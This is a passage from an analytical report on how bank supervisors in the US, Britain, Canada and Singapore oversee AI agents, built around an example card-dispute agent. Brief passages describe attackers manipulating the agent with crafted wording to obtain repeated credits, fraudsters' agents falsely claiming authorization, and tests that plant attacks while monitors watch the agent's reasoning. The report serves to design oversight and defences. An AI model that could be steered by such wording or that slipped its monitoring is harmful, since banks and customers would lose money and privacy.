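| Decision consequence | A wrong credit, refusal or letter | A wrong recommendation, refusal or letter |
| Reversibility | The bank can usually recover a credit, but not recall a letter | The bank still cannot recall a letter |
| Customer and financial impact | Up to $2.4 million a month at the average credit, or $10 million if every credit reached the limit | No direct payments, but customers may still lose valid claims |
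| Autonomy | Pays, writes and closes cases alone | Writes and closes cases alone |
| Data sensitivity | Reads customers' card transactions | Same |
| Explainability | Low, because nobody can fully explain the language model | Same |
| Provenance | Language model rented from a vendor | Same |
| Permission scope | Transactions, policy, payments, letters, case closure | Same, less payments |
| Interdependencies | Vendor, card records, payment software | Vendor and card records |

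The assessment should include the $10 million figure because the OCC's principle covers misuse as well as failure. A fraudster who finds a wording that reliably produces a $499 credit can use it repeatedly without breaching the limit. The OCC treats an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, the points where an intruder can get in. It had already warned in May that AI was making attacks easier and faster, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026).

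The dispute agent's authority resembles that of the OCC's example of an agent that can initiate transactions, so the dispute agent belongs toward the stricter end of a bank's range of controls. It ranks below the very top because each payment is small and the bank can usually get the money back. An agent that sent large wire transfers to other banks would rank higher.

Removing the authority sharply reduces the money at stake, but other risks remain. The agent still reads private data, sends letters that nobody can recall and can close a valid claim without paying it. To lower the risk to that of an internal drafting tool, the bank would also have to give staff the job of sending the letters and closing the cases. All three versions would use the same language model despite their different risks, which illustrates the OCC's point about sophistication.

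How far the agent's tier drops depends on how the bank weighs the factors. A bank that thinks mainly about its own losses would lower it a lot, while one that gives equal weight to customer harm would barely change it. An examiner should therefore ask for the bank's reasoning as well as the tier. The examiner should also check that the agent has really lost its authority, because staff who approve every recommended credit within three seconds are leaving the decision to the agent.

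### Approving actions and watching them

According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a human on the loop generally monitors the agent actively and has both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. Banks may choose between this and having a human in the loop approve actions, depending on an action's consequences and reversibility, the agent's autonomy and the volume of work.

More cases mean more possible harm, which is a reason to require approval in advance, but they also make approval expensive and tedious. At two minutes each, the dispute agent's 670 daily cases would take 22 hours to approve, or three people's time. A bank could afford that, but the reviewers might not still be reading carefully at the end of the day, especially if almost every case had been fine.

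"Practical ability" is a demanding test for a human on the loop. If the agent's letters go out the moment it writes them, a supervisor watching a screen can see a mistake but cannot stop it. Holding each letter for an hour and flagging any that contains another customer's name would give the supervisor a real chance to act. Credits need less delay because the bank can reverse them.

The OCC discloses that AI helped prepare the text of the framework and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

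### Validation, testing and evidence

SR 26-2 leaves out agents, but the OCC addresses them in a component called "Model Risk Management Extensions". According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC says certain principles of model risk management may be instructive for developing, validating, governing and monitoring agents. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to an agent's potential consequences, its rate of change, its non-determinism (giving different outputs for the same input) and its reliance on outside or continuously updated models.

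Most of these adjustments make sense for the dispute agent. Because it is non-deterministic, validators should run the same complaint many times. Because the vendor can update the language model, they should test after each update rather than on a fixed schedule. And because they can't inspect the language model, they should put more effort into testing the whole agent.

Of the four reasons for adapting the work, only low consequences justify a less independent review. An agent that changes often, behaves unpredictably and runs on someone else's model needs a disinterested reviewer at least as much as a scorecard does. This reading fits the OCC's main principle, under which higher-consequence uses may warrant "more independent validation".

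The range, rigor, frequency and independence of testing may likewise depend on materiality. For the dispute agent, that means testing credits and letters to customers far more heavily than the notes it writes for staff. Once the agent is in use, the OCC has banks consider rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. If 99.9% of the agent's letters are correct, average performance is excellent, but at one letter per case the bank still sends 20 bad letters a month. If those letters disclose other customers' transactions, the bank needs to count them separately and set a much lower threshold for them.

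The OCC also mentions observing an agent in real time, which could reveal the hidden changes in reasoning that worried Narayanan and Nagaraj.

Documentation belongs to the assurance pillar, which is meant to provide evidence that controls continue to work. An approval signed on launch day is weak evidence of that. A bank could demonstrate the 500-dollar limit to an examiner who knows nothing about language models by showing the log of larger requests that the payment software has rejected, or by submitting a test request for 501 dollars while the examiner watches.

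Keeping full records reduces customers' privacy. The OCC counts prompts, outputs and logs as new data that a bank may need to govern, and its privacy component covers collecting no more data than necessary and deleting it. A complete record of a dispute contains the customer's transactions and whatever the customer wrote about them, so the privacy officer wants most of it deleted even though the auditor wants all of it kept for years.

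Assurance also includes vendor risk. This makes sense when a bank rents its language model, because the vendor has to supply some of the evidence.

The OCC puts independent challenge in the same component as internal audit. But auditors usually check whether a bank followed its procedures, while challenge, in the sense supervisors have used since 2011, means questioning whether the design is right. An auditor could confirm that someone completed every form for the dispute agent even if nobody had asked whether the agent should write to customers unsupervised. An examiner should look for at least one case where a reviewer's objection led to a change in the agent. Examiners can see such changes even where reviewers and developers share a department.

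### The state supervisors' guide

The OCC's framework is for national banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published its own guide for examiners in September, about seven weeks before the OCC. The guide covers generative AI and contains risk tiers, questions examiners may ask and documents they may request. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) says it gives banks a clearer view of what an examination may involve. State regulators also oversee many financial technology companies, and PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats the guide as relevant to them too.

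Most of the largest banks have national charters, so the state guide covers many small institutions. The federal agencies consider SR 26-2 least relevant to these banks, which are likely to rent a finished agent from a vendor instead of building one. A list of questions helps an examiner who has never inspected an agent, and a list of documents helps a bank with a small compliance staff. But a bank could prepare the documents and neglect the controls. For example, a procedure for shutting down an agent is easy to write, so an examiner learns more by asking when somebody last tried it.

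With separate sets of tiers, a national bank and a state bank that buy the same dispute agent from a vendor could also put it in different tiers and test it at different intervals. The vendor might build for the stricter bank or leave each bank to handle the difference.

### What an examiner can do about a problem

Suppose an examiner finds that a bank has never tested whether its dispute agent sends letters to the wrong customers, though no letter has yet gone to the wrong customer. Neither the OCC's framework nor SR 26-2 gives the examiner a standard to enforce, so the examiner can rely only on the law and the general power to act against unsafe or unsound practices.

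Federal agencies have also been narrowing the grounds for criticism. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to reserve formal criticism mainly for violations of law and for practices that could reasonably be expected to materially harm a bank's financial condition. The untested letters might not qualify, because a large bank can absorb the cost of a few misdirected ones. Even $10 million a month in bad credits may not threaten such a bank. An examiner may be able to cite a breach of privacy law once a letter has disclosed someone's transactions, but testing would then be too late to protect that customer.

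The agencies have reasons for restraint. An OCC release, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency*, describes recent changes as a return to "a risk-based approach rooted in law" and lists them alongside the removal of reputation risk from examinations and relief for community banks. Model validation is one example of what the OCC wanted to correct. *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* explains that the agency said earlier guidance had been misinterpreted. Community banks need not validate models every year, the agency said, and examiners would not criticize them solely for how often they do so if the frequency suits their risks. A small bank with one stable scorecard gains little from an annual validation. Another reason for restraint with agents is that the tests are still unsettled, so an examiner could force a bank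 to pay for a useless one.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called in October for the limits to be scrapped. Law360 reports that she objects to the higher bar for both issuing and escalating criticism.

On agents, her side has the stronger argument. A bad scorecard produces missed payments that examiners can track for months before the losses become serious. An agent has a short history and can do damage in an afternoon, so most of what examiners can find beforehand are process faults, such as a missing test, permissions that are too broad, or a kill switch that nobody is responsible for. A rule that discounts such faults does little harm when applied to scorecards but a great deal when applied to agents. The agencies could address much of the concern about overreach by allowing early criticism only for agents whose failure would seriously harm the bank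 or its customers, and they could use the OCC's own principle to decide which agents qualify.

Until then, examiners will depend heavily on persuasion. Many banks will run the missing test because an examiner asked about it. If a bank declines, the examiner has to show that the bank is breaking the law or engaging in an unsafe practice.

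## British and Canadian rules that cover AI as a kind of model

Supervisors in Britain and Canada define a model broadly enough to include AI agents, so a bank there has to list, validate and approve an agent as it would a credit scorecard. It also has to find evidence that the agent works, although several of the usual tests don't work on agents. If an examiner found that a bank had never tested its dispute agent's letters, the examiner could cite these rules.

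### The British definition

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect on 17 May 2024. The statement, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), takes most of its definition of a model from the American guidance of 2011. The main difference is that a model's output may be qualitative. Banks questioned this in the consultation. The PRA replied in *PS6/23* (2023), the policy statement that accompanied the principles, that it wanted the definition to cover AI with qualitative output, such as software that recommends products to customers.

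The dispute agent fits this definition. Its language model uses statistical methods to turn a complaint into a letter, which is a qualitative output. The PRA describes models as informing business decisions, and it counts operational banking activities as business decisions. Crediting a customer is one such activity, so the definition covers the agent even though it acts rather than only informing a decision. SS1/23 does not mention agents, so this is an interpretation, but a bank would struggle to argue that the agent falls outside the definition.

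The software that enforces the 500-dollar limit is not a model in Britain either, but the PRA still expects sound, documented controls over calculations that follow fixed rules. British guidance therefore covers the limit in a way that SR 26-2 does not.

SS1/23 applies only to British-incorporated banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It does not cover banks that use the standard formulas or the London branches of foreign banks, though the PRA expects every firm to manage the risks of its models. Like the American threshold of $30 billion, this test has little to do with whether a firm uses agents.

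### Five principles and a senior manager

| Principle | What it would mean for the dispute agent |
|---|---|
| Identification and risk classification | The bank lists the agent and assigns it a risk tier based on materiality and complexity |
| Governance | The board decides how much model risk to accept, and a senior manager answers for the whole framework |
| Development, implementation and use | Developers state the agent's purpose, document it, and test it before launch and after material changes |
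| Independent validation | People who did not build the agent review it, and monitoring continues while it is in use |
| Model risk mitigants | If the agent performs badly, the bank restricts it, for instance by cutting its credit limit to $100 |

Unlike American regulators, the PRA expects each bank to name the most senior manager responsible for the risks of its models, usually the chief risk officer. That manager may delegate the work but remains accountable for it.

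A senior manager can answer for whether anyone validated the agent and whether the monitoring works, even though nobody can answer personally for 670 disputes a day. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, consider overall accountability more important than having a person in the loop. Accountability will not stop a bad letter from going out, but it gives the senior manager a strong reason to ask why letters go out without a delay.

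The PRA is also firmer than the American agencies about validator independence. It expects validators to have separate reporting lines from the people who develop and own models.

### What British supervisors have said about AI since 2025

In October 2025 the PRA discussed AI with the chief risk officers of 21 firms. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), cover machine learning in general and do not treat agents separately, but several findings also apply to agents. Some firms' policies required AI models to be rated at least medium in complexity, but their inventories listed them as low. The PRA also warned that checking performance every six months may be too slow for models that recalibrate themselves. The dispute agent would handle 120,000 cases in that time. Because some models may deteriorate abruptly, the PRA suggested approving a fallback model in advance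 and, in extreme cases, having a kill switch.

Banks use tools such as SHAP and LIME to explain machine learning models by estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction. The PRA also pointed out that these tools assume the inputs are unrelated, and can rank the wrong inputs as most important when the inputs are correlated. Almost every word in a customer's complaint depends on the words around it, so such a ranking would be poor evidence of why the agent granted a credit.

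The Bank of England (2026) summarized three roundtables from late 2025, two for banks and one for insurers. Several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. But several also said that traditional validation would not be sustainable as agents spread, because it depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits around the whole system. The firms were talking to their own supervisor, so the praise may be partly tact, and the criticism is probably more informative.

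On 1 April 2026 two deputy governors of the Bank, Breeden and Woods (2026), wrote to ministers that the principles were neutral about technology but deliberately included factors relevant to AI. The deputy governors planned to build on the principles during the year, using what supervisors had learned about good practice. The PRA amended SS1/23 that month, but its *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) show that it added only a sentence about capital models.

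Other British regulatory bodies have since addressed agents directly. On 23 November the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), with expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned the same month that autonomous AI could amplify market volatility, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee was looking at agents in different institutions that respond to similar information. Banks would not find that problem through validation under SS1/23, because each bank examines only its own models.

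### Canada's Guideline E-23

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final text of *Guideline E-23* on 11 September 2025, according to the law firm Blakes. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers every federally regulated financial institution, including insurers, trust and loan companies and the branches of foreign banks, whereas its 2017 predecessor covered only deposit-takers. It applies to institutions of any size, but OSFI expects less of small and simple ones.

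OSFI defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, "including AI/ML methods", that processes input data to generate results. The definition doesn't require the inputs or results to be numbers, so the dispute agent is a model. Some institutions asked for a narrower definition, but Munipalle replied for OSFI in *Guideline E-23*, a letter sent with the final text, that it had left the definition "intentionally broad".

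To keep the work manageable, OSFI lets an institution exempt models of negligible risk from most requirements if it approves and tracks the exemptions. The dispute agent would not qualify, because autonomy and effect on customers can both raise a model's risk rating, and the agent pays and writes to customers by itself.

The guideline covers a model's design, review, deployment, monitoring and retirement. For the dispute agent, the bank would first write down why it needs an agent and how much explanation the agent's decisions require. Reviewers independent of the developers would then assess the agent, and someone with the right authority would approve it. The bank would test it in the live environment, monitor it, and have a contingency plan in case it failed or became unavailable.

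Two of these steps are hard to carry out with a rented language model. OSFI expects the data used to develop a model to be accurate, representative and traceable to its source. The bank can show this for its dispute policy and test cases, but not for the text the vendor used to train the language model. OSFI also expects institutions to keep a retired model for a while as a benchmark or fallback, but a bank cannot do this once the vendor has withdrawn the model.

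### What the validators examine

Validators could examine the language model alone, the agent, or the whole process, including the staff who take over difficult cases. Under both rules, the agent is the natural unit to validate, with the language model as one of its components. The PRA expects an independent review to cover all of a model's components, and it expects validators to assess how the supporting system fits together. OSFI lists third-party models and sub-components among the things a review may include.

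The PRA also expects a bank to satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to standards as strict as the bank's own. This is hard to do for a language model. But the PRA accepts that vendors need not disclose proprietary information, and it asks for enough documentation to validate the bank's use of the product. In practice, the bank would test the language model on its own disputes rather than try to judge it in general.

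An agent with a good language model can still refuse valid claims if the dispute policy it retrieves is out of date. Members of the AI Consortium, a group of industry and academic experts convened by the British authorities, therefore favored managing risk across the "AI model system". They wanted tests of both the whole system and its parts, because a vendor or bank can update one part independently of the others. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record these as members' views, not official policy.

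It is harder to tell whether the rules cover the whole process. Customers suffer if staff take a month to deal with the cases the agent hands over, but neither supervisor clearly includes that delay in model validation. A bank would have to cover it through its ordinary checks on operations.

Both rules are better suited than SR 26-2 to a bank with ten agents that run on one rented language model. The PRA expects a firm-wide inventory that shows how models depend on one another, and OSFI wants each inventory entry to list the model's dependencies. The bank can list the language model once and link all ten agents to it, so staff can see what an update affects.

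### Who approves a vendor's update

In Britain, the bank's policy must name the committee or person who approves model changes and set criteria for which changes are material. If the vendor announces a new version of the language model and the update is material, developers compare the agent's output before and after the change with actual outcomes. Validators then review the results and make a recommendation, and the named approver decides. The senior manager is accountable for this procedure but need not approve each update.

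In Canada, a change to a model's algorithms, parameters or supporting components should prompt a review, and OSFI mentions monitoring for version updates. The higher the agent's risk rating, the more senior the person who approves the change. The vendor cannot approve it for the bank in either Canada or Britain.

This assumes that the bank can refuse the update, so its contract has to lock in the version and require the vendor to give notice of changes and keep the old version available long enough to compare it with the new one.

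The comparison can miss changes in rare errors. Suppose the old version grants a wrong credit in 1% of cases and the new one in 2%. On 2,000 closed disputes, the bank would expect about 20 errors from the old version and 40 from the new, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But if the share of letters that disclose another customer's transactions rises from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, the bank would expect about two such letters from the old version and four from the new, a difference that could easily be chance. The bank would need around 20,000 cases, a full month's work for the agent, to detect that increase as clearly as the rise in wrong credits.

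Small updates can also add up to a material change. The PRA advises banks to track changes that are individually immaterial, so a bank should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one its validators originally approved.

### Including agents or leaving them out

The best argument for treating AI as a kind of model is that it makes clear who has to do what. The bank must list the agent, independent people must review it, and a named person or committee must approve changes to it. They can do all of this without being able to explain a language model. Under footnote 3 of SR 26-2, each American bank decides whether to do any of it.

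The drawback is that a bank may have to provide evidence that nobody can produce. OSFI allows an institution to approve a model with known weaknesses if other safeguards compensate for them, or if those responsible justify its use. The PRA treats the use of an unvalidated model as an exception that should be temporary, but a bank may never be able to inspect the inner workings of a language model it rents. A British bank therefore has to argue that tests of the agent's results, together with hard limits on its actions, amount to validation. Firms at the Bank's roundtables wanted to move towards this approach, but SS1/23 does not specify how much of this evidence is enough.

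Broad rules can also make risk tiers less useful. Members of the AI Consortium reported that generative AI is often classified as high risk under SS1/23, which makes it harder to match controls to the danger. If a tool that drafts internal memos sits in the same tier as the dispute agent, validators can't use the tier to decide where to start. Members suggested taking mitigating factors into account, but this fits awkwardly with OSFI's approach, which rates risk before controls. Under a strict reading, a bank would rate the dispute agent as if the 500-dollar limit did not exist, although the bank could reply that the limit is part of the agent's approved use.

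On balance, including AI in model risk rules seems better than excluding it. The main weakness of inclusion is the tests the rules require, and a supervisor can accept different tests while still requiring an inventory, a reviewer and an approver. If the rules exclude AI, cautious banks will probably set up similar controls anyway, but careless ones would not be required to. The evidence for this view is still thin, because the PRA's published findings are about machine learning in general and E-23 has not yet taken effect. A supervisor can also write separate guidelines for AI, as Singapore's has.

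### A bank that operates in all three countries

Which rules apply depends partly on where the bank has its headquarters. The PRA applies SS1/23 to a British group's overseas branches and subsidiaries, so it covers an agent in the New York branch of a London bank even though American guidance excludes that agent. SS1/23 does not cover the London branch of a New York bank, but it does cover the bank's British subsidiary if that subsidiary has permission to use its own capital models. The New York bank's Canadian operations come under E-23 from May 2027, whether they are a branch or a subsidiary.

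The PRA lets a subsidiary rely on its parent group's validation under certain conditions, but a footnote limits "parent group" to British groups. The London subsidiary of an American bank may therefore not be able to rely on a validation done in New York.

Separate national standards are impractical, for example when a vendor updates an agent. A bank's London and Toronto offices may need weeks to test and approve the new version, while its New York office could switch the same day. The bank would then be running two versions of one agent, each with its own test results and faults. Firms at the Bank of England's roundtables complained that differing national rules raised their costs and kept them from using AI across borders. For an agent used in all three countries, it is simplest to run one model risk program that satisfies both the PRA and OSFI and apply it in the United States as well,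 even though American competitors may do less.

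## Singapore's AI guidelines and how banks put them into practice

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on managing the risks of AI. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, whereas SS1/23 and Guideline E-23 cover an agent only if it counts as a model. The MAS guidelines are not law, and ignoring them carries no penalty in itself, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it judges how risky the firm is.

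### From model risk to AI risk

MAS began by issuing 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018 (Linklaters, *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*). In December 2024 it made recommendations on what it still called AI model risk management (Mondaq, *Managing Artificial Intelligence*). When MAS proposed the guidelines in November 2025, it dropped "model" from the title. The proposal drew on its 2024 review of how banks used AI (press release in Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management*, 2025).

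Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that institutions may adopt the final guidelines in two phases. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* says that the expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on staff skills and on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from 7 October 2028. If the final text follows the draft's layout, a bank would have to list and rate its agents in the first phase, and test and monitor them in the second.

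That order makes sense, because a bank can't test agents it hasn't found. But a bank could rate its dispute agent as high risk in October 2027 and let it handle another 240,000 cases before the testing expectations apply. If something went wrong, the bank's board would struggle to defend the delay, because the board is responsible for AI risk from the first date.

MAS also intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance for agents would be useful. Unlike the American agencies, it applied its general principles to agents straight away and postponed only the more detailed guidance.

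### What counts as AI

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 draft, gives three meanings that "AI" could have.

| Term | Meaning in the draft | In the dispute agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A method that converts assumptions and input data into estimates, decisions or recommendations | The rented language model |
| System | One or more models, with other machine-based components | The whole agent, including its tools |
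| Use case | The real-world context in which a bank applies a model or system | Crediting customers who dispute card payments |

The use case makes the biggest practical difference. If the bank gives the dispute agent a second job, answering staff questions about the dispute policy, the software stays the same. But an inventory of use cases would have two entries, and the bank could approve the second job after a much lighter review. If a manager lets the agent handle disputed bank transfers as well as card payments, the bank also has a new use case, which it could easily miss if it tracks only software versions, because nobody has changed any code.

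The draft left out tools whose outputs depend solely on predefined logic or rules, so the software that enforces the 500-dollar limit does not count as AI, just as it does not count as a model elsewhere. A credit scorecard could be classified either way, because its output comes from a fixed table of points but the bank used statistics to set those points. Writing rules for AI does not end the arguments about definitions, but it shifts them to simpler tools that banks already know how to control.

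ASIFMA (2026), the Asian securities industry's trade association, objected to parts of the draft. It wanted MAS to base oversight on context, use and impact, and to rely on its existing technology risk guidelines, especially where AI is embedded in a service that is not specifically an AI service. For example, if a vendor added an AI assistant to video-call software that a bank has used for years, the bank would have to find, list and rate the assistant, although its technology department already reviews the software. ASIFMA has a point about duplication in that case. Its argument is weaker for the dispute agent, because technology controls mostly deal with outages and intruders, and the agent can send a customer a wrong letter without either being involved.

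### How a bank rates an agent

Under the draft, a bank would rate each use of AI on at least its impact, complexity and reliance. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) describes impact as the potential consequence if the AI fails or someone misuses it, and attributes complexity partly to the technology. Reliance is roughly how much the bank depends on the AI, for instance to make the final decision. The dispute agent would rate high on all three.

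SR 26-2 does not treat reliance as a separate factor, although it matters a great deal for agents. If a member of staff decided every case and used the agent only to collect the documents, the agent's complexity and the sums at stake would be the same, but the bank would rely on it far less.

MAS also proposed that banks rate the risk twice, before and after controls. Members of Britain's AI Consortium found that a rating that ignores controls can put most generative AI in the top risk tier. Rating the risk twice avoids this and also shows how much the bank's safety depends on each control.

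If the dispute agent wrongly grants a credit in 1% of its 20,000 monthly cases, the $500 limit caps the loss from those 200 mistakes at $100,000 a month. At the average credit, the loss would be about $24,000. Without the limit, one mistake on an expensive holiday could cost thousands. The limit lowers the financial risk considerably, but it doesn't reduce the risk that a letter discloses another customer's transactions. A single rating after controls would hide this difference, so the bank should rate the financial and disclosure risks separately.

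The second rating also depends on the controls working, and a department that wants its agent approved has an incentive to assume that they do. It would be safer to use the rating before controls to decide how thoroughly validators test the agent, and the rating after controls to decide whether it may go live.

### The dispute agent's path to approval

The table shows how the main steps of MAS's draft, as Baker McKenzie describes them, apply to the dispute agent. The middle column gives MAS's proposal, and the last column gives one way the bank could carry it out.

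| Stage | What MAS proposed | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Clear responsibility for identifying AI | The card department registers the agent and names an owner |
| Rating | Impact, complexity and reliance, before and after controls | Risk staff check the owner's rating |
| Testing | Tests in proportion to the risk, and guardrails for known limitations | Developers run the agent on closed disputes and on planted attacks |
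| Review | Independent review before launch, plus a technology and cybersecurity review | Validators who did not build the agent repeat some of the tests |
| Launch | Human oversight, and contingency plans for high-risk AI | The agent starts with a 100-dollar limit, and trained staff stand by |
| Use | Monitoring and control of changes | Validators test again after each vendor update |
| Retirement | Clear controls for AI that is no longer needed or exceeds risk tolerance | The owner switches the agent off at a threshold set before launch |

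Much of this would be familiar to anyone who has put a scorecard through validation. The main additions are cybersecurity review, human oversight and the treatment of vendors.

Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* explains that, under the draft, a bank would test a vendor's AI on the bank's own data and do extra testing if the vendor disclosed too little. Closed disputes are good test data because a language model may have learned the answers to a published test from its training text, but the bank's private case files were probably not in that text.

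Closed disputes are also an imperfect test, because staff make mistakes when deciding them. If staff wrongly refused 5% of valid claims, an agent that copied their decisions perfectly would score 100% and go on refusing similar valid claims. Validators should therefore decide a sample of the cases themselves, without seeing what the staff or the agent decided.

The final guidelines hold institutions accountable for the AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This covers more than the language models a bank rents. If a bank hired an outside company to handle its disputes and that company used its own agent, the bank would still be accountable for what the agent did. It would need a contract giving it access to the test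 results and logs.

The draft also called for banks to review their human oversight regularly. Staff must approve each credit above 500 dollars, but a log of approvals does not show that anyone read the cases. The bank could add 25 deliberately wrong recommendations to a month's work and count how many the staff reject. If they reject only ten, the bank should not treat their approval as a strong control when it rates the agent.

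### Deciding in advance when to stop

MAS expects boards and senior managers to set a clear risk appetite for AI, which the OCC does not require of American banks. For an agent, the stated appetite is useful only if someone can tell when the agent has exceeded it. The owner of the dispute agent cannot measure a "low appetite for privacy breaches", for example, but staff can apply a limit of one letter a month that discloses another customer's transactions.

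Testing alone can't show that the agent meets such a limit. If validators check 3,000 letters and find no disclosure, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand. But the agent sends 20,000 letters a month, so there could still be up to 20 disclosures a month. To be equally confident of no more than one a month, validators would have to check about 60,000 letters and find none. It would take less work to use a program that holds back any letter containing another customer's name or card number, and validators could test that program directly.

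The draft also included periodic reviews of the combined risk of all the AI a bank uses, whereas the OCC tells banks they need not aggregate this risk. Such a review would show how many of the bank's agents depend on the same rented language model.

### Whether there are enough validators

In its draft guidelines, MAS proposed that institutions regularly review whether their staff had the skills and time to manage AI risk. Firms had already told the Bank of England that traditional validation would not be sustainable as agents spread.

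For example, a bank with six validators, each working about 45 weeks a year, has 270 weeks a year to review its 60 uses of AI. If a full review takes a validator three weeks, and each use needs one review before launch and another after each of two vendor updates, the bank needs 540 weeks, twice what it has.

Risk ratings can close the gap. If only 20 of the uses are high risk and the other 40 get a two-day check each time, the total falls to 228 weeks. But if the bank rates ten more as high risk, the total rises to 306 weeks and the validators fall behind again. Overcautious ratings therefore take time away from the agents that could do the most harm. A bank that is short of validators also has an incentive to rate risks too low, so the people who assign the ratings should not be the ones who have to clear the backlog.

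The two-phase timetable gives banks until October 2028 to hire and train people. Even banks with enough money may struggle to do this, because validators of AI agents must understand statistics, software security and the business, and few people know all three well.

### Project MindForge and what banks report about themselves

MAS left much of the practical detail to the industry. In Project MindForge, a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners worked with MAS on a toolkit for managing AI risk. The toolkit, which they published on 20 March 2026, covers traditional, generative and agentic AI (Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026)).

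According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, the toolkit's main document is an "operationalisation handbook" with guidance and case studies from participating institutions. A shorter executive handbook is for firms at different levels of experience with AI. Four days after the toolkit appeared, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI, with two more case studies.

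The law firm Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* treats the MindForge handbook and the draft guidelines as companion documents. The MindForge consortium published the handbook in March, while MAS was still reviewing comments on the draft, and MAS issued the final guidelines in October. A bank that had already based its procedures on the handbook should check them against the final text before October 2027.

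Practitioners know things that a supervisor does not, such as how long a review takes and which forms are often filled in badly. But MAS will judge the firms that helped write the handbook, so they have an interest in describing good practice as close to what they already do. Most of the 24 firms are also large. An insurer with 80 employees may have no validation team and could copy the forms without having anyone qualified to complete them.

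The case studies are limited evidence of actual practice because institutions are describing their own approval processes and choosing which projects to present. MAS's 2024 review is better evidence because a supervisor examined the banks from outside, but it predates most of the agents that banks now run. A case study would be most convincing if it described an agent that reviewers had rejected or restricted, and the test that led them to do so.

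Outsiders have confirmed more about where firms use agents than about how well firms check them. *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. It also covers a warning by the Financial Stability Board that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed". The list of uses doesn't show how many of those agents have been independently tested. Aldridge and Krawciw's count of money managers with a formal AI policy is more relevant to how well firms check agents, but a firm can have a policy without ever having validated an agent.

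### Agents that handle clients' money

Singapore is also preparing for agents with much more authority than the dispute agent. In July 2026, MAS and industry partners began work on safeguards for agents under a program called BuildFin.ai (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). In November, Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS, made safe transactions by agents one of three national AI missions for finance (Gan, 2026, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*).

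Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, wants banks and wealth managers to set strict limits on such agents. He asked why an agent should have "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager", according to Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*. The comparison is helpful because firms already have limits for portfolio managers, such as which assets they may buy and how much they may put into one company, and could apply the same limits to an agent from its first day.

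Limits designed for people may be too loose for an agent, though. Suppose an agent manages 2,000 portfolios of $500,000 each and may move up to 2% of a portfolio, or $10,000, in one trade. If it misreads one piece of news, it could make the same bad trade in every portfolio and move $20 million within minutes. A person would probably take days to do that, and a colleague might notice. The firm therefore also needs to limit how much the agent can trade across all clients in an hour or a day.

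The guidelines cover the AI that an institution uses, but customers may also use their own agents to make payments or file disputes with a bank. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* that MAS is developing a "Know Your Agent" protocol to help institutions establish such an agent's identity, authority and mandate. The name echoes "know your customer", the checks that banks make before they open an account.

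If an outside agent disputes a hotel charge, the bank would want to know which customer it represents, whether that customer authorized it, and whether it may accept a partial refund. The bank's dispute agent can't safely rely on the complaint for this, because a fraudster's agent can write that it has permission. The bank needs a separate check, such as a credential that the customer issued and can withdraw. Chia Der Jiun, the head of MAS, said in November that many institutions had not yet established terms or channels for agents to use their services.

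## Classifying what can go wrong with an agent

Before a bank can rate or test its dispute agent, it has to list the ways the agent could fail. The two headings in the 2011 guidance, error and misuse, are too broad for software that reads documents from strangers and pays out money. Industry groups, researchers and security specialists have since drawn up more detailed lists. These divide the risks differently, so a bank that relies on one list may miss a control it would have found using another.

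### The Treasury's framework

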